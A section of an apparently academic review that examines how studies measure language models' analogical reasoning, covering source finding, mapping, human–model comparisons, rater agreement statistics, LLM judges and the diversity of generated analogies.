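Counting whole analogies gives a lower aligning score than counting single pairs. Suppose a model aligns ten analogies of four pairs each, getting five completely right and swapping two parts in each of the other five. It has 30 of 40 pairs right, or 75%, but only 50% of the analogies. GPT-4's results in 2023 show the same effect, with 73% of pairs correct but only 58.5% of analogies. If Barakat and Kochmar had counted single pairs in both tasks, the gap between the scores would probably have been even wider.

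Comparing each answer with a single reference has the opposite effect, because it understates how well a model produces analogies. SCAR compares the respiratory system to an engine and pairs oxygen with fuel, lungs with combustion chamber, and breathing muscles with piston. But an engine also needs oxygen to burn its fuel, so a model could reasonably pair oxygen with the engine's air supply and still get no credit. Nobody knows how often this happened, so the true gap between the two abilities could be large or small.

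Yuan and colleagues anticipated this problem in an experiment where models had to pick out the parts of both systems from background texts before pairing them. Because SCAR might not include every reasonable pair, two people checked the models' pairs for 50 analogies. They accepted enough pairs that the researchers suggested adding the new ones to the dataset. Barakat and Kochmar used only the automatic score, and they acknowledge that the 0.7 cut-off is a rule of thumb they did not test.

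The rise from 30% to 41% with background texts seems to come more from finding the expected words than from better mapping. Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each text so that it mentioned all the parts in the answer key, so a model that reads the text about engines can copy "combustion chamber" and "piston" from it. Llama 3.1 8B, which was nearly the worst at aligning, went from 27% to 44% with the texts and overtook most of the larger models.

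### Finding a source

Source finding gives the model even less information. Barakat and Kochmar gave each model a target, with or without a list of its parts, and asked for 20 possible sources in order of preference. A model passed on a target if any of the 20 was close enough in meaning to a source that SCAR lists for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, passing on 75.4% of targets when it had the list of parts, and the other leading models were within a few percentage points.

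"Close enough" meant a similarity above 0.374, which is a low bar. Correct pairs in SCAR averaged 0.368 on this measure and randomly shuffled pairs averaged 0.180, but the two groups overlapped a great deal, so no cut-off could have separated them cleanly. Twenty attempts make the problem worse. If each unsuitable source had a 5% chance of passing by accident, and the attempts were independent, a model would pass 64% of the time with nothing but unsuitable sources:

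1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 5% is made up for illustration, and a model's 20 ideas for the same target won't be independent. Still, a pass rate of 75% is hard to interpret without the score for 20 sources drawn at random.

The measure can also count good sources as failures. A sieve is a sensible source for natural selection, as Bhavya and colleagues accepted, but it isn't close in meaning to artificial selection. A model that listed the sieve and 19 bad ideas could fail the test. The 75% may therefore overestimate or underestimate how often models find something useful.

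Some of the sources that the models proposed were good. Grok-4-Fast suggested a sticking plaster for platelets, which help to seal wounds. Gemini suggested a voting committee for a random forest, a computer method that combines the predictions of many simple decision rules. Both sources are familiar and share the relation that matters. Other suggestions were much worse. Llama 3.1 405B offered "industrialization" for the Industrial Revolution, which is almost the same thing. Llama 3.1 70B offered "half-life" for isotope dating, which relies on half-lives, so a learner who needs the method explained probably doesn't know the source either. Qwen3-14B suggested gasoline for gas diffusion, apparently because of the word "gas".

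### Does it help to list the parts?

Structure-mapping theory suggests that a model should find better sources if it first considers how the target's parts fit together. Barakat and Kochmar tested a version of this by comparing prompts with and without a list of the target's parts. Including the list raised the average source-finding score by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. The list may have added nothing to what the models had already learned, such as that an atom has a nucleus and electrons. It also left out the relations between the parts, and according to the theory, those relations determine whether a source is suitable.

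Listing the parts seemed to help much more with explanations. The models received both target and source and had to explain the analogy. A program then measured how close each explanation was in meaning to the one in SCAR. The average similarity was 0.72 when the prompt only named the two systems, about 0.85 when it listed the parts of both, and 0.83 when it also paired the parts. Background texts barely improved the similarity.

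This improvement reflects how the reference explanations are written more than how well the models write. SCAR explains each analogy pair by pair, in entries such as "Oxygen corresponds to fuel". A model that is given the parts to discuss will naturally use the same words in the same arrangement, so its explanation will be more similar to the reference even if its reasoning is no better. If the score measured understanding of the mapping, the correct pairing should have raised it much more than the bare lists did, but the two scores are almost the same.

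GPT-4 also wrote the first drafts of the reference explanations. Yuan and colleagues had people check them, and about 69% were accurate. The students who made the dataset then corrected the other 495. In Barakat and Kochmar's test, GPT-4.1-mini's explanations came closest to these references. This may mean that it explained the analogies best, or only that it writes like an earlier model from the same company. Naming the parts may well help a model give a clearer explanation, but testing that would require people to read the explanations.

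### Picking from a list of candidates

Selection is easier to test when the candidates are fixed. In another of Barakat and Kochmar's experiments, a search program compared each target with all the sources in SCAR and a second dataset, and kept the ten closest in meaning. Llama 3.1 70B then chose the best. When Llama was given only the names, its first choice matched the source in SCAR for 17.5% of targets, while the program's top result matched for 19.5%. Llama did better than the program only when it was given more information, reaching 22.2% with background texts and 24.5% with the parts in the answer key.

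These scores are very low partly because Llama could not choose a source that the program had left out of the ten, and some of its "wrong" choices may have been as good as SCAR's. Comparing the conditions is more informative. Llama chose no better than a program that ignores relations when it was given only names, but somewhat better when it was given the parts, as one would expect if it compared the parts.

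Barakat and Kochmar also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 sources that each model had generated: keeping the model's first idea, taking the source closest in meaning to the target, and having Llama choose. A model judge rated the resulting analogies from 1 to 3. Analogies from the closest sources averaged 1.66, while those from the first ideas and from Llama's choices both averaged 2.07, so having Llama choose brought no overall improvement over keeping the first idea. Closeness in meaning is evidently a poor guide to what makes a good source, much as people's own reminders were in the experiments with Karla the hawk.

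### Two stories and two problems

In the tests based on SCAR, a model could fail at selection by preferring one reasonable source to another. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) wanted a case where one source is right and the other is wrong. They compared business students with GPT-4 in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*. The journal version, *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (2026), extended the comparison to eight models.

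Everyone in the experiment read two stories. One was Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem, with the doctor's solution of several weak beams included. In the other, shipwrecked sailors said that dolphins had pushed them to safety. Biologists later found that dolphins nudge swimmers in all directions, and only the sailors who were pushed towards land returned to describe it. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived.

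Each solver then got one of two business problems. In the factory problem, a factory on the coast needs a new way to bring in supplies. Shipping has become too expensive, there is no room for an airport, and neither the roads nor the railway can carry everything. The intended solution follows the doctor's method by sending several small flows of supplies that meet at the factory. In the training problem, a company tries out a course that employees can drop at any time. Those who finish it report a 23% rise in productivity, but when the company makes the course compulsory, productivity falls by 8%. The explanation is the same as for the dolphins, because the company heard only from people who had found the course worth finishing.

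The human participants were 199 students at a French business school; 107 worked without a hint, and 92 were told they could use one of the stories. In the journal version, each of the eight models attempted each of the two problems 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, for a total of 512 trials.

With the hint, 9% of people solved the factory problem and 37% solved the training problem, compared with 6% and 20% without it. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 3 mini and o3-mini. Their success rates with the hint were between 60% and 100%. GPT-5 marked the answers by checking whether they followed the same chain of causes as the right story, and its marks mostly agreed with the researchers' earlier marking by hand.

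### Precision and recall

A correct solution doesn't show that the solver got it from a story, so the researchers also asked which stories each solver had used. The table below, called a confusion matrix, gives the answers for the radiation story from the 92 people who received the hint.

| | Claimed to use the radiation story | Did not claim to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory problem, where the story fits | 12 | 34 |
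| Training problem, where it doesn't | 6 | 40 |

Precision is the share of claimed uses where the story really fitted the problem. Here people claimed to use the story 12 + 6 = 18 times, and it fitted 12 times:

precision = 12 / (12 + 6) = 67%

Recall is the share of suitable occasions on which people claimed to use the story. It fitted the factory problem, which 12 + 34 = 46 people tried to solve:

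recall = 12 / (12 + 34) = 26%

Someone who claims to have used both stories every time has 100% recall, because they never miss the right one, and 50% precision, because each story fits half the problems. GPT-4 came close to this in the 2025 preprint. With the hint, its responses listed the radiation story as used in 29 of 30 trials and the dolphin story in all 30.

| Solver | Story | Precision | Recall |
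|---|---|---|---|
| People, no hint | Radiation | 43% | 6% |
| People, no hint | Dolphins | 100% | 22% |
| People, hint | Radiation | 67% | 26% |
| People, hint | Dolphins | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4, hint | Radiation | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4, hint | Dolphins | 50% | 100% |

Puranam and colleagues conclude that people miss valid analogies but seldom misapply them, while GPT-4 does the opposite. The results support this, but the rate of misapplication shows it more clearly than precision does. People's 43% precision without a hint is based on only seven claims, because those who tried the factory problem almost never used the radiation story. Of the 59 people given the training problem without a hint, only 4 misapplied the story to it. With the hint, 6 of 46 people did, compared with 14 of 15 GPT-4 trials.

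The other models mostly followed GPT-4's pattern. With a hint, every model except Mistral 7B had a recall of about 100%. Precision varied more. The reasoning models came close to the human level, and Grok 3 mini did better than people with the dolphin story. It is therefore doubtful that people are better at rejecting bad analogies than the best models in this study, all of which are now old.

The journal version reports a precision near zero for most models without a hint, but some of these figures may come from models that chose neither story rather than the wrong one. In the preprint, GPT-4 without a hint never claimed to use either story, so its precision was zero divided by zero. That is undefined, but the researchers recorded it as zero.

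Mistral's results are odder, with zero precision and zero recall even though between 80% and 100% of its answers counted as accurate. The researchers explain that a model can seem accurate by never claiming a story. But never claiming one should give only 50% accuracy, because each story fits half the problems, and GPT-4 did get 50% in the preprint when it claimed nothing. The journal version may have counted some cases differently for Mistral, but the researchers don't explain how in their description of the method.

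### What a misapplied story looks like

Some answers misused the stories by relying on surface similarity. For the factory problem, GPT-4 drew on the dolphins and suggested moving goods with underwater drones, and one student recommended sustainable transport inspired by sea animals. For the training problem, some answers went from the doctor's targeted beams to "targeted training programs", although the two have little in common beyond the word "targeted".

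The reasoning models' mistakes were more often about structure. They generated the advice that a company should replace one course for everybody with a different course for each department, just as the doctor had replaced one strong beam with several weaker ones. This carries over a relation and isn't bad advice, but it doesn't explain why the trial went so well and the full programme so badly. A manager would probably find this kind of mistake harder to spot than the one about the underwater drones.

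A misapplied story doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In one response that the researchers list as an error, GPT-4 compared the training course to radiation therapy, but also said that employees who expected no benefit could drop out of the trial, which is very close to the explanation in the answer key. GPT-4 seems to have solved the problem and added the radiation story because the hint suggested using one. If so, its low precision partly measures how readily it follows suggestions, a possibility the researchers themselves raise.

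### The stories were already there

Nobody in the experiment had to retrieve anything from long-term memory, so it can't support Puranam and colleagues' description of the models as good at retrieving analogies, or their suggestion that managers use them to come up with candidates. The models had both stories in the same conversation and were given the hint to use one. The human participants had summarised the stories only minutes earlier. Gick and Holyoak found that people can remember a story perfectly and still not think of using it. A recall of 100% shows that a model will use a story when given a hint, but thinking of the doctor's beams unprompted, out of everything in its training text, would be a much harder test.

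Barakat and Kochmar's source-finding task is closer to real retrieval, and its results offer some support for using models to suggest candidates. But their targets were mostly standard school and university topics, for which the web already has plenty of analogies. A company with an unusual problem would need analogies that the web may not already have.

The experiment is better as a test of selection, though a simple one with only two candidates. Asking which stories a solver had used was a weak measure, since a model could answer yes to both. The researchers also asked the models which story had been more useful. Comparing those answers would be a cleaner test, because a model that had named both stories without using both would still have to pick one.

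### Can solvers report what they used?

Precision and recall in this study depend on solvers' reports of their own thinking, and some results suggest that these reports were unreliable. With the hint, 12 people said they had used the radiation story on the factory problem, but only 4 people solved it, so at least 8 of the 12 named the right story without reaching the intended solution. They may have misunderstood the story, or looked back at their answer and decided that the story must have played some part. All 12 still count as successes in the recall figure.

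GPT-4's reports had the opposite problem. Without a hint, it never claimed to use the dolphin story, yet 14 of its 15 answers to the training problem gave the explanation that the story illustrates. It could have used the story without reporting it, but more likely it didn't need the story, because survivorship bias is well known and the training problem is a fairly typical example. Trials in which GPT-4 saw neither story would have settled the question.

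The solutions are better evidence than the reports. GPT-4 proposed the split-and-meet solution to the factory problem in 1 of 15 trials without the hint and in all 15 with it. The stories and the problem were the same in both conditions, so the hint must have made the difference, and the most natural explanation is that GPT-4 then applied the doctor's method to the factory. GPT-3 had behaved similarly with the general and the tumour. For the training problem, the hint raised the number of successes only from 14 to 15, so we can infer very little about analogy from GPT-4's success there.

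### Strong and weak steps

The strongest evidence of model ability is for pairing given parts. The task has a clear answer key, random guessing scores low, and the better models from 2025 did nearly as well as the two people who tried it. GPT-4's change of approach on the factory problem also supports this, since it could apply a solution from one subject to another once it was clear that it should.

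Models seem weaker at choosing analogies. Llama 3.1 70B beat a crude measure of similarity only when it was given more than the names of the target and sources, and most of the models in the business experiment accepted whatever story they were offered. The reasoning models were more selective, so this weakness may already have shrunk in newer systems. The evidence on finding sources and supplying their parts depends too much on similarity cut-offs to quantify either ability, although the sticking plaster and voting committee examples show that models can find good sources for at least some familiar topics.

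Being good at one step doesn't guarantee a good analogy, because each step depends on the one before. Barakat and Kochmar tested mapping with sources that people had already chosen, and they note that errors would probably build up if a model did every step itself. A model that starts with gasoline as its source for gas diffusion will have trouble finding any parts worth pairing.

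## How generated analogies are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

A free-text analogy has no answer key, so researchers use a program to measure how similar it is to an analogy someone wrote earlier, or have people or another language model rate it. These methods can give opposite results. In the 2022 InstructGPT study, a program scored the explanation task higher than source finding, but people scored it lower.

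### Closeness to a reference text

Programs can score all 31,000 texts in a study like that of Bhavya and colleagues, who tried three that compare two texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, ignoring any words in between. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. BLEURT, their main measure, is a language model trained to predict how similar in meaning people would find the two texts.

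ROUGE-L is simple enough to work out by hand. One reference analogy in the study begins "Ligase is similar to a sewing machine, as it binds two elements". If those 12 words were the whole reference, the score would be

F = 2 × (words matched in order) / (words in the new text + words in the reference)

The table applies this to three made-up texts.

| Text | Words matched | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ligase is similar to a sewing machine, as it cuts two elements | 11 | 22 / 24 = 0.92 |
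| Ligase is like a sewing machine | 5 | 10 / 18 = 0.56 |
| Ligase works like glue because it joins broken strands of DNA | 2 | 4 / 23 = 0.17 |

The first text scores highest, although it is false because ligase joins DNA rather than cutting it. The second explains nothing. The third is a reasonable analogy but scores lowest because it uses a different source. BLEURT can account for the similar meanings of "joins" and "binds", but it would still be comparing a text about glue with one about a sewing machine.

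### Why BLEURT and the raters disagreed

Bhavya and colleagues also had the largest InstructGPT model explain concepts without asking for an analogy, and compared some texts with the reference for the wrong concept. The table gives the BLEURT score of the best prompt in each case.

| What the prompt asked for | Compared with the right reference | Compared with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| A plain explanation | 0.445 | 0.349 |
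| An analogy (source finding) | 0.462 | 0.375 |
| An explanation of a given analogy | 0.515 | 0.385 |

Asking for an analogy raised the score by only 0.017, and naming the source in the prompt raised it by another 0.053. Every wording of the explanation task, which names the source, scored higher than every wording of source finding, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of prompt. But people approved more of the model's texts in source finding (67%) than in the explanation task (54%).

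The likely reason is that the prompt contained part of the reference. The reference for ligase mentions a sewing machine, and so does any answer to "Explain how ligase is analogous to a sewing machine." Repeating the phrase brings an answer closer to the reference, whether or not the explanation is good. In source finding, a model that compares ligase to glue doesn't get this overlap. Bhavya and colleagues note that, without the human ratings, they would have concluded that the explanation task was easier. They add that measures like BLEURT can't assess whether the reasoning is sound.

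The researchers tested the three programs before relying on them. Each program gave higher scores when the reference was the right one. Each also scored plain explanations lowest and explanations of a given analogy highest, which the researchers expected because they assumed that a model would do better when it had the source. But human ratings suggested the opposite for the largest model, which they used in this test. The researchers had therefore probably taken an error in the programs' ranking as evidence that the programs worked.

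BLEURT scores are also doubtful within a single task. At temperature zero, all three prompts for a plain explanation scored higher (0.430 to 0.445) than "What analogy is used to explain ligase?" and its equivalents (0.427). But the scores rose with model size, as the human ratings did, so BLEURT can at least distinguish a very weak model from a strong one.

### Where to set the cut-off

Barakat and Kochmar also measured closeness to a reference, using vectors, but then marked each answer right or wrong. A source counted as right if its similarity was above 0.374, and a part of a source if its similarity was at least 0.7. Both tests used the same program to make the vectors, so a similarity of 0.5 passed the first test but failed the second. The difference in thresholds alone could explain some of the gap between the 75% pass rate for finding sources and the 30% pass rate for supplying parts.

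Barakat and Kochmar set the lower cut-off at the value that a third of the correct pairs in SCAR exceed. They describe these pairs as the dataset's analogies, so the cut-off seems to reflect how close a target is to its own source, such as the atom to the solar system. But they used it to decide whether a model's proposed source was close enough to SCAR's source, which is a different comparison. A better cut-off would come from pairs of sources that people had judged equally good for the same target.

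The researchers did not test the higher cut-off, and reporting the scores at several cut-offs would have shown how much the choice mattered. Vectors also respond to wording, a more basic problem that neither cut-off fixes. In a separate test, the researchers' search program found SCAR's source more often when the source's name shared words with the target's name, a surface similarity that a good analogy doesn't need.

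### How far people agree

A human reader can accept glue as a source and notice that ligase doesn't cut. Readers often disagree with one another, though, and researchers report this with statistics that allow for lucky agreement. Bhavya and colleagues used kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each approve half of the texts, so that they would agree on 50% by chance. Agreement on 67.5% then gives a kappa of 0.35, the 2022 value for the explanation task, and agreement on 77.5% gives 0.55, the 2022 value for source finding.

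The seven graduate students in Barakat and Kochmar's study scored analogies from 1 to 3, so the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.38 for coherence (whether the comparison makes intuitive sense), 0.38 for explanatory power and 0.34 for the soundness of the mapping. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended 0.8 for firm conclusions and about 0.67 for tentative ones. Agreement may have been lowest for mapping because checking a mapping takes the most knowledge, but with 45 analogies a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. When Barakat and Kochmar measured disagreement by the spread of scores instead, it was greatest for explanatory power.

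The students agreed more (0.48) when they ranked three sources for the same target by how useful they would be for learning, apparently because they had similar preferences but different ideas of what deserves a 3. For platelets, the coherence of the sticking plaster was among the most disputed scores in the study, yet all seven students put the plaster, a "tiny repair crew" and beads in the same order.

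Rankings didn't always help. For economics, the students hardly agreed on whether a marketplace, a household budget or an ecosystem was the best source. They also agreed little about encryption, where the choices were a locked box, a locker and a sealed envelope. Those three are so alike that low agreement may just mean the options were equally good.

Agreement also depends on how varied the texts are. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026), 15 people rated analogy quality from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.64. A third of the texts came from prompts for a literal explanation and averaged 1.32, while texts from prompts that asked for an analogy averaged 3.80. Raters can easily agree that a text with no analogy should score low, so including the literal texts probably raised the alpha.

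In *ANVIL*, by contrast, 11 computing teachers rated nine analogies, nearly all favourably, but alpha was at most 0.15. Agreement scores can be this low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two teachers each approve 90 of 100 analogies. They both approve 82, both reject 2 and disagree about 16, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each approved 90% at random would agree on 82% anyway, so kappa is only (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

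*ANVIL* therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects much less for chance agreement when nearly all the ratings are the same. AC1 would be 0.80 for the made-up teachers. For the real ones, it was 0.77 for how well the analogy covered the concept and 0.71 for the strength of the mapping. The teachers agreed that most of the analogies were adequate. However, the made-up teachers each rejected ten analogies, only two of which were the same, and AC1 doesn't reflect this. The low figure is more relevant for anyone who wants to catch bad analogies before a class sees them.

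### Language models as judges

Barakat and Kochmar used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their model judge. Its instructions defined the three criteria and described each score from 1 to 3. The instructions also included ten scored examples, because early trials without examples gave less stable results. The researchers compared the model's scores with each student's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the analogies in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

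| Criterion | Agreement among students (alpha) | Claude's average correlation with a student | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.382 | 0.368 | 0.130–0.581 |
| Soundness of mapping | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.124–0.507 |
| Explanatory power | 0.381 | 0.511 | 0.269–0.678 |
| Ranking of sources | 0.479 | 0.495 | 0.128–0.705 |

Alpha and Spearman's correlation are different measures, but the figures suggest that Claude agreed with a typical student about as well as the students agreed with one another. That makes it no better than a passable substitute for one more student when judging mappings.

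Barakat and Kochmar conclude that Claude matches people better on rankings than on scores. This is true for coherence and mapping but not for explanatory power, where the seven ranking correlations average 0.495, slightly below the 0.511 for scores. Claude doesn't seem to have ranked anything itself. They refer to its "implicit ranking", presumably worked out from its scores, so the study can't show whether asking a judge to rank would work better than asking it to score.

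Claude gave all 12 models that generated analogies higher marks for coherence than for mapping. When each model's first idea was used as the source, coherence averaged 2.46 and mapping 1.84. Barakat and Kochmar infer that models often produce analogies that seem plausible but have incomplete mappings. This is probably right, and it fits the chatbot's tug-of-war analogy and InstructGPT's comparison of DNA to a drop of water.

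But the size of the gap means little, because under the instructions a 3 in mapping requires several precise correspondences across the main parts of both systems, while a 3 in coherence requires only an obvious connection. Even the ten examples average 2.2 for coherence and 1.9 for mapping. The instructions also refer only to a target and a source, and Claude was asked whether properties of one "could" map to the other. This suggests that Claude was judging how promising a comparison was, not a mapping that a model had written out.

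Some of the scored examples are also questionable. One compares compound interest to a snowball rolling downhill and gets 1 for coherence because the domains "differ fundamentally", though analogies are supposed to connect different domains. Another compares the atom to the solar system and gets full marks for mapping, though its explanation doesn't mention that electrons repel each other. A judge that follows this example could easily pass an explanation with the same omission.

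The judge in *ANVIL*, GPT-5.2, used a more detailed procedure: it listed the properties in a concept's definition, scored how well the analogy covered and matched each one, and quoted the relevant words as evidence. *ANVIL* averaged the scores from three runs. Their agreement with the teachers' median scores was 0.66 for coverage and 0.67 for mapping, far higher than the teachers' agreement with one another. But medians smooth out individual differences, and *ANVIL* had added three deliberately flawed analogies to the nine real ones. With only 12 analogies, three that are easy to reject can raise the agreement a good deal.

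A judge can also match people without being right, if the people disagree among themselves. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had models find analogies between research problems in different fields. A model judge then scored how insightful the mappings were, how far apart the fields were and how original the analogy was. They report that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. That is less reassuring if people agreed poorly, and when people in the same study chose the more novel of two proposed solutions, their kappa was only 0.445.

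Judges may also be too lenient. Chandak and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini marked exam answers without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as right. Nobody has shown the same for analogies, but a lenient judge seems likely to pass a fluent explanation that contains a false correspondence.

### A public contest for scoring methods

Bhavya and four colleagues proposed the Long-Form Analogy Evaluation Challenge in 2024 to encourage better automatic scoring. The proceedings of INLG (2024), a conference on text generation, list it as a new proposal, separately from that year's completed contests. *ANVIL* later adapted its criteria from the proposal.

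*Analogy Evaluation Challenge* (Bhavya and Noviello, 2026) announced a new round of the contest, with entries due by 10 August 2026. Each entry had to predict people's ratings of analogies for computing concepts, presented both as text and as animated videos. The organisers planned to score entries by how closely their ranking of the analogies matched the human ranking. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. If the human ratings are as inconsistent as those in *ANVIL*, even a very good method could get a low score.

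### Poor measurement or different readers?

People can agree closely when they rate text by language models. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 general responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. Something about analogies, or about the way researchers ask people to rate them, makes agreement harder.

If the disagreement is random error, averaging will remove much of it. A standard formula estimates the reliability R of the average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

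R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If we use alpha as a rough value of r, the students' alpha of 0.34 for mapping gives 0.78 for the average of all seven students' scores. By this estimate, the average is fairly trustworthy even though any one student's score is not.

If readers differ in what helps them, averaging their scores hides important differences. Comparing encryption to a locked box may help one reader and tell another nothing new, and an average of 2 describes neither reader's experience. Barakat and Kochmar found a hint of such differences. The student whose scores matched Claude's least had the academic background least like the others', and a third of the targets came from computer science. But this was only one student, and careless scoring might also explain the mismatch.

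How to interpret disagreement between raters probably depends on the criterion. An analogy can help one reader and not another, so people can disagree about whether it helps and all be right. Disagreement about a mapping that depends on a fact, such as whether electrons attract each other, is more likely to come from missing knowledge, vague instructions or different standards. Asking the same people to rate the same analogies again a few weeks later would help to separate noise from real differences between raters. People who change their answers are adding noise, while people who are consistent but differ from one another have different needs or standards. None of these studies appears to have repeated the ratings in this way.

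### What a sound score would check

One way to test a scoring method is to alter a good analogy in known ways and check whether the score changes as expected. For example, the analogy between the atom and the solar system could be altered in the following ways.

| Change | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Match the nucleus to a planet and the electrons to the sun | Mapping falls |
| Add that electrons attract each other, as planets do | Accuracy falls |
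| Keep only "the atom is like the solar system" | Explanation falls, choice of source stays the same |
| Use Saturn and its rings instead, explained equally well | Little change |
| Reword the text without changing its meaning | No change |

A program that measures closeness to a reference would probably fail several of these tests. It would mark down Saturn and the rewording, and might barely penalize the swapped parts. A person or model judge giving one verdict on the whole text could pass more of them. It would be better still to list each pair and inference and have someone who knows the subject mark each one true or false. Readers from the intended audience could then rank the accurate analogies by how much they help.

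The marker should also check what the analogy leaves out. One of *ANVIL*'s animations presented a stack, a way of storing data in which a program can reach only the top item, as a pile of pancakes. The pile is familiar and its parts correspond to those of a stack, but teachers noticed that the animation showed the whole pile at once, which obscured the rule that only the top item can be reached.

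## Whether the analogies are remembered, repeated or new

Teachers of computing have long explained a stack as a pile of plates, so a model that compares it to a pile of pancakes may be only slightly varying something in its training text. A quality score doesn't measure this. It helps to ask separately whether an analogy was in the training text, whether the model keeps returning to the same few ideas, and whether anybody had thought of the analogy before. For example, a model could explain the atom with ten different analogies that all come from textbooks, or with the same new analogy ten times.

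### Why a stock analogy is weak evidence

A stock analogy is fine for a learner, because teachers have used it long enough to know where it fails. A new one has not been tested this way and may well be worse.

As evidence of reasoning, though, an answer counts only if reasoning makes it more likely than recall would:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(answer if the model reasons) / P(answer if it only recalls)

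Suppose a model that compares relations would answer "the solar system" 90% of the time, and a model that only recalls would give that answer 95% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.95, so the answer barely changes the odds that a model is comparing relations. A good analogy that appears in no text would have a much higher ratio, because recall would rarely produce it.

For the same reason, a stock analogy is hardly evidence against reasoning either. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) concludes that a model comparing the brain to a computer was relying on known analogies from its training data. That is plausible, but the paper argues for it without testing it.

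### Ten analogies for each sentence

Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, measured repetition directly by giving ten models a sentence and asking for an analogous one. When the sentence began "Don't judge a person", for example, the answers repeatedly used a book or a quiet river. Five of the models were closed, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and five were small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote ten analogies per sentence. In one prompt the researchers asked only for an analogy, in another they asked for the same relations in a completely different domain, and in a third they asked the model to be as creative and diverse as possible.

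The sentences came from a collection of literary metaphors, from AnaloBench, and from MUNCH, which tests whether models understand metaphors. The paper gives inconsistent counts. The main text and the appendix both give 340 sentences for AnaloBench, but the main text gives 203 literary metaphors and 1,000 MUNCH sentences, while the appendix gives 262 and 300. The total is therefore either 1,543 or 902. Either is a fair size, but anyone repeating the study would need the correct figures.

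The simplest of the measures is pairwise distance, the average distance between the vectors of two analogies over the 45 pairs that ten analogies make. It is 0 when all ten vectors point the same way. With the prompt for variety, the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.49. It is hard to say whether that is high or low. Ten analogies in two tight groups of five, 0.2 apart within a group and 0.8 apart between groups, would average

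(20 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.8) / 45 = 0.53

and so would ten analogies that were all moderately different from one another. The appendix also defines the diversity score differently from the main text, as half distance and half variety of wording.

Shen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini sort each set of ten into topics. People who checked a tenth of the results agreed with the sorting 95% of the time. The main text reports an average of only two topics per set, even with the prompt for variety, and 3.5 for the most varied model, Grok 4.5. The appendix reports a higher average for the five open models, which produced 3.0 topics across the three datasets with the prompt for variety and 2.1 with the plain prompt. A count of topics also ignores their sizes, so a set with nine books and one river has two topics, the same as a set with five of each.

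To compare models, the researchers used MAUVE, a measure designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It turns two collections of text into vectors, groups similar vectors and checks how often each collection falls into each group. A score near 1 means the collections are very alike. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.72, and most other pairs of closed models also overlapped heavily, though Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from GPT-5.2 and Claude. Some overlap is inevitable when two models answer the same questions in the same format. According to the main text, these analogies came from the prompt for variety, but according to the appendix they came from the plain one, in which case the models weren't asked for variety.

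The prompt used to test variety may also have made models look more repetitive than they are. According to the main text, it asked for ten distinct analogies, but the prompt in the appendix asks for one sentence, so each model apparently answered ten times without seeing its earlier answers. A person who forgot each answer before giving the next would probably repeat a favourite too. Asking for ten different analogies in one reply would better test how many ideas a model has.

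### Variety and quality

The researchers also tried several ways of making the open models' output more varied, and had GPT-4o-mini score the quality of each analogy from 1 to 5. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B. Top-p limits the choice of each word to the most likely ones, and G2 adjusts word probabilities based on earlier answers.

| Method | Diversity score | Topics in ten analogies | Quality |
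|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.36 | 2.2 | 4.35 |
| Prompt for variety | 0.53 | 3.2 | 3.90 |
| Top-p | 0.61 | 2.4 | 4.05 |
| G2 | 0.61 | 1.9 | 1.08 |

More variety generally came with lower quality, in the other open models as well, but how much quality fell depended on the method. With top-p, Llama's diversity score rose by two-thirds and its quality fell by 0.3 points. According to the appendix, the top-p runs used a temperature of 1.5, against 0.7 for the plain prompt. The higher temperature is a more likely cause of the added diversity than top-p, which on its own narrows the choice of words.

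G2 ties for the highest diversity score, but its analogies were almost worthless, scoring about 1 for quality with all five models. This looks more like a fault in how the researchers ran G2 than a real trade-off between quality and diversity. Still, it shows that nonsense can score well for diversity. Top-p scored higher for diversity than the prompt asking for variety but produced fewer topics, which suggests that it mostly varied the wording.

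### How much repetition is too much?

Shen and colleagues did not ask people to write ten analogies for each sentence, so there is no human score to compare with the two or three topics. A better-known claim about repetition also lacks a human comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Across 100 open-ended requests, a model's answers to the same request usually had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

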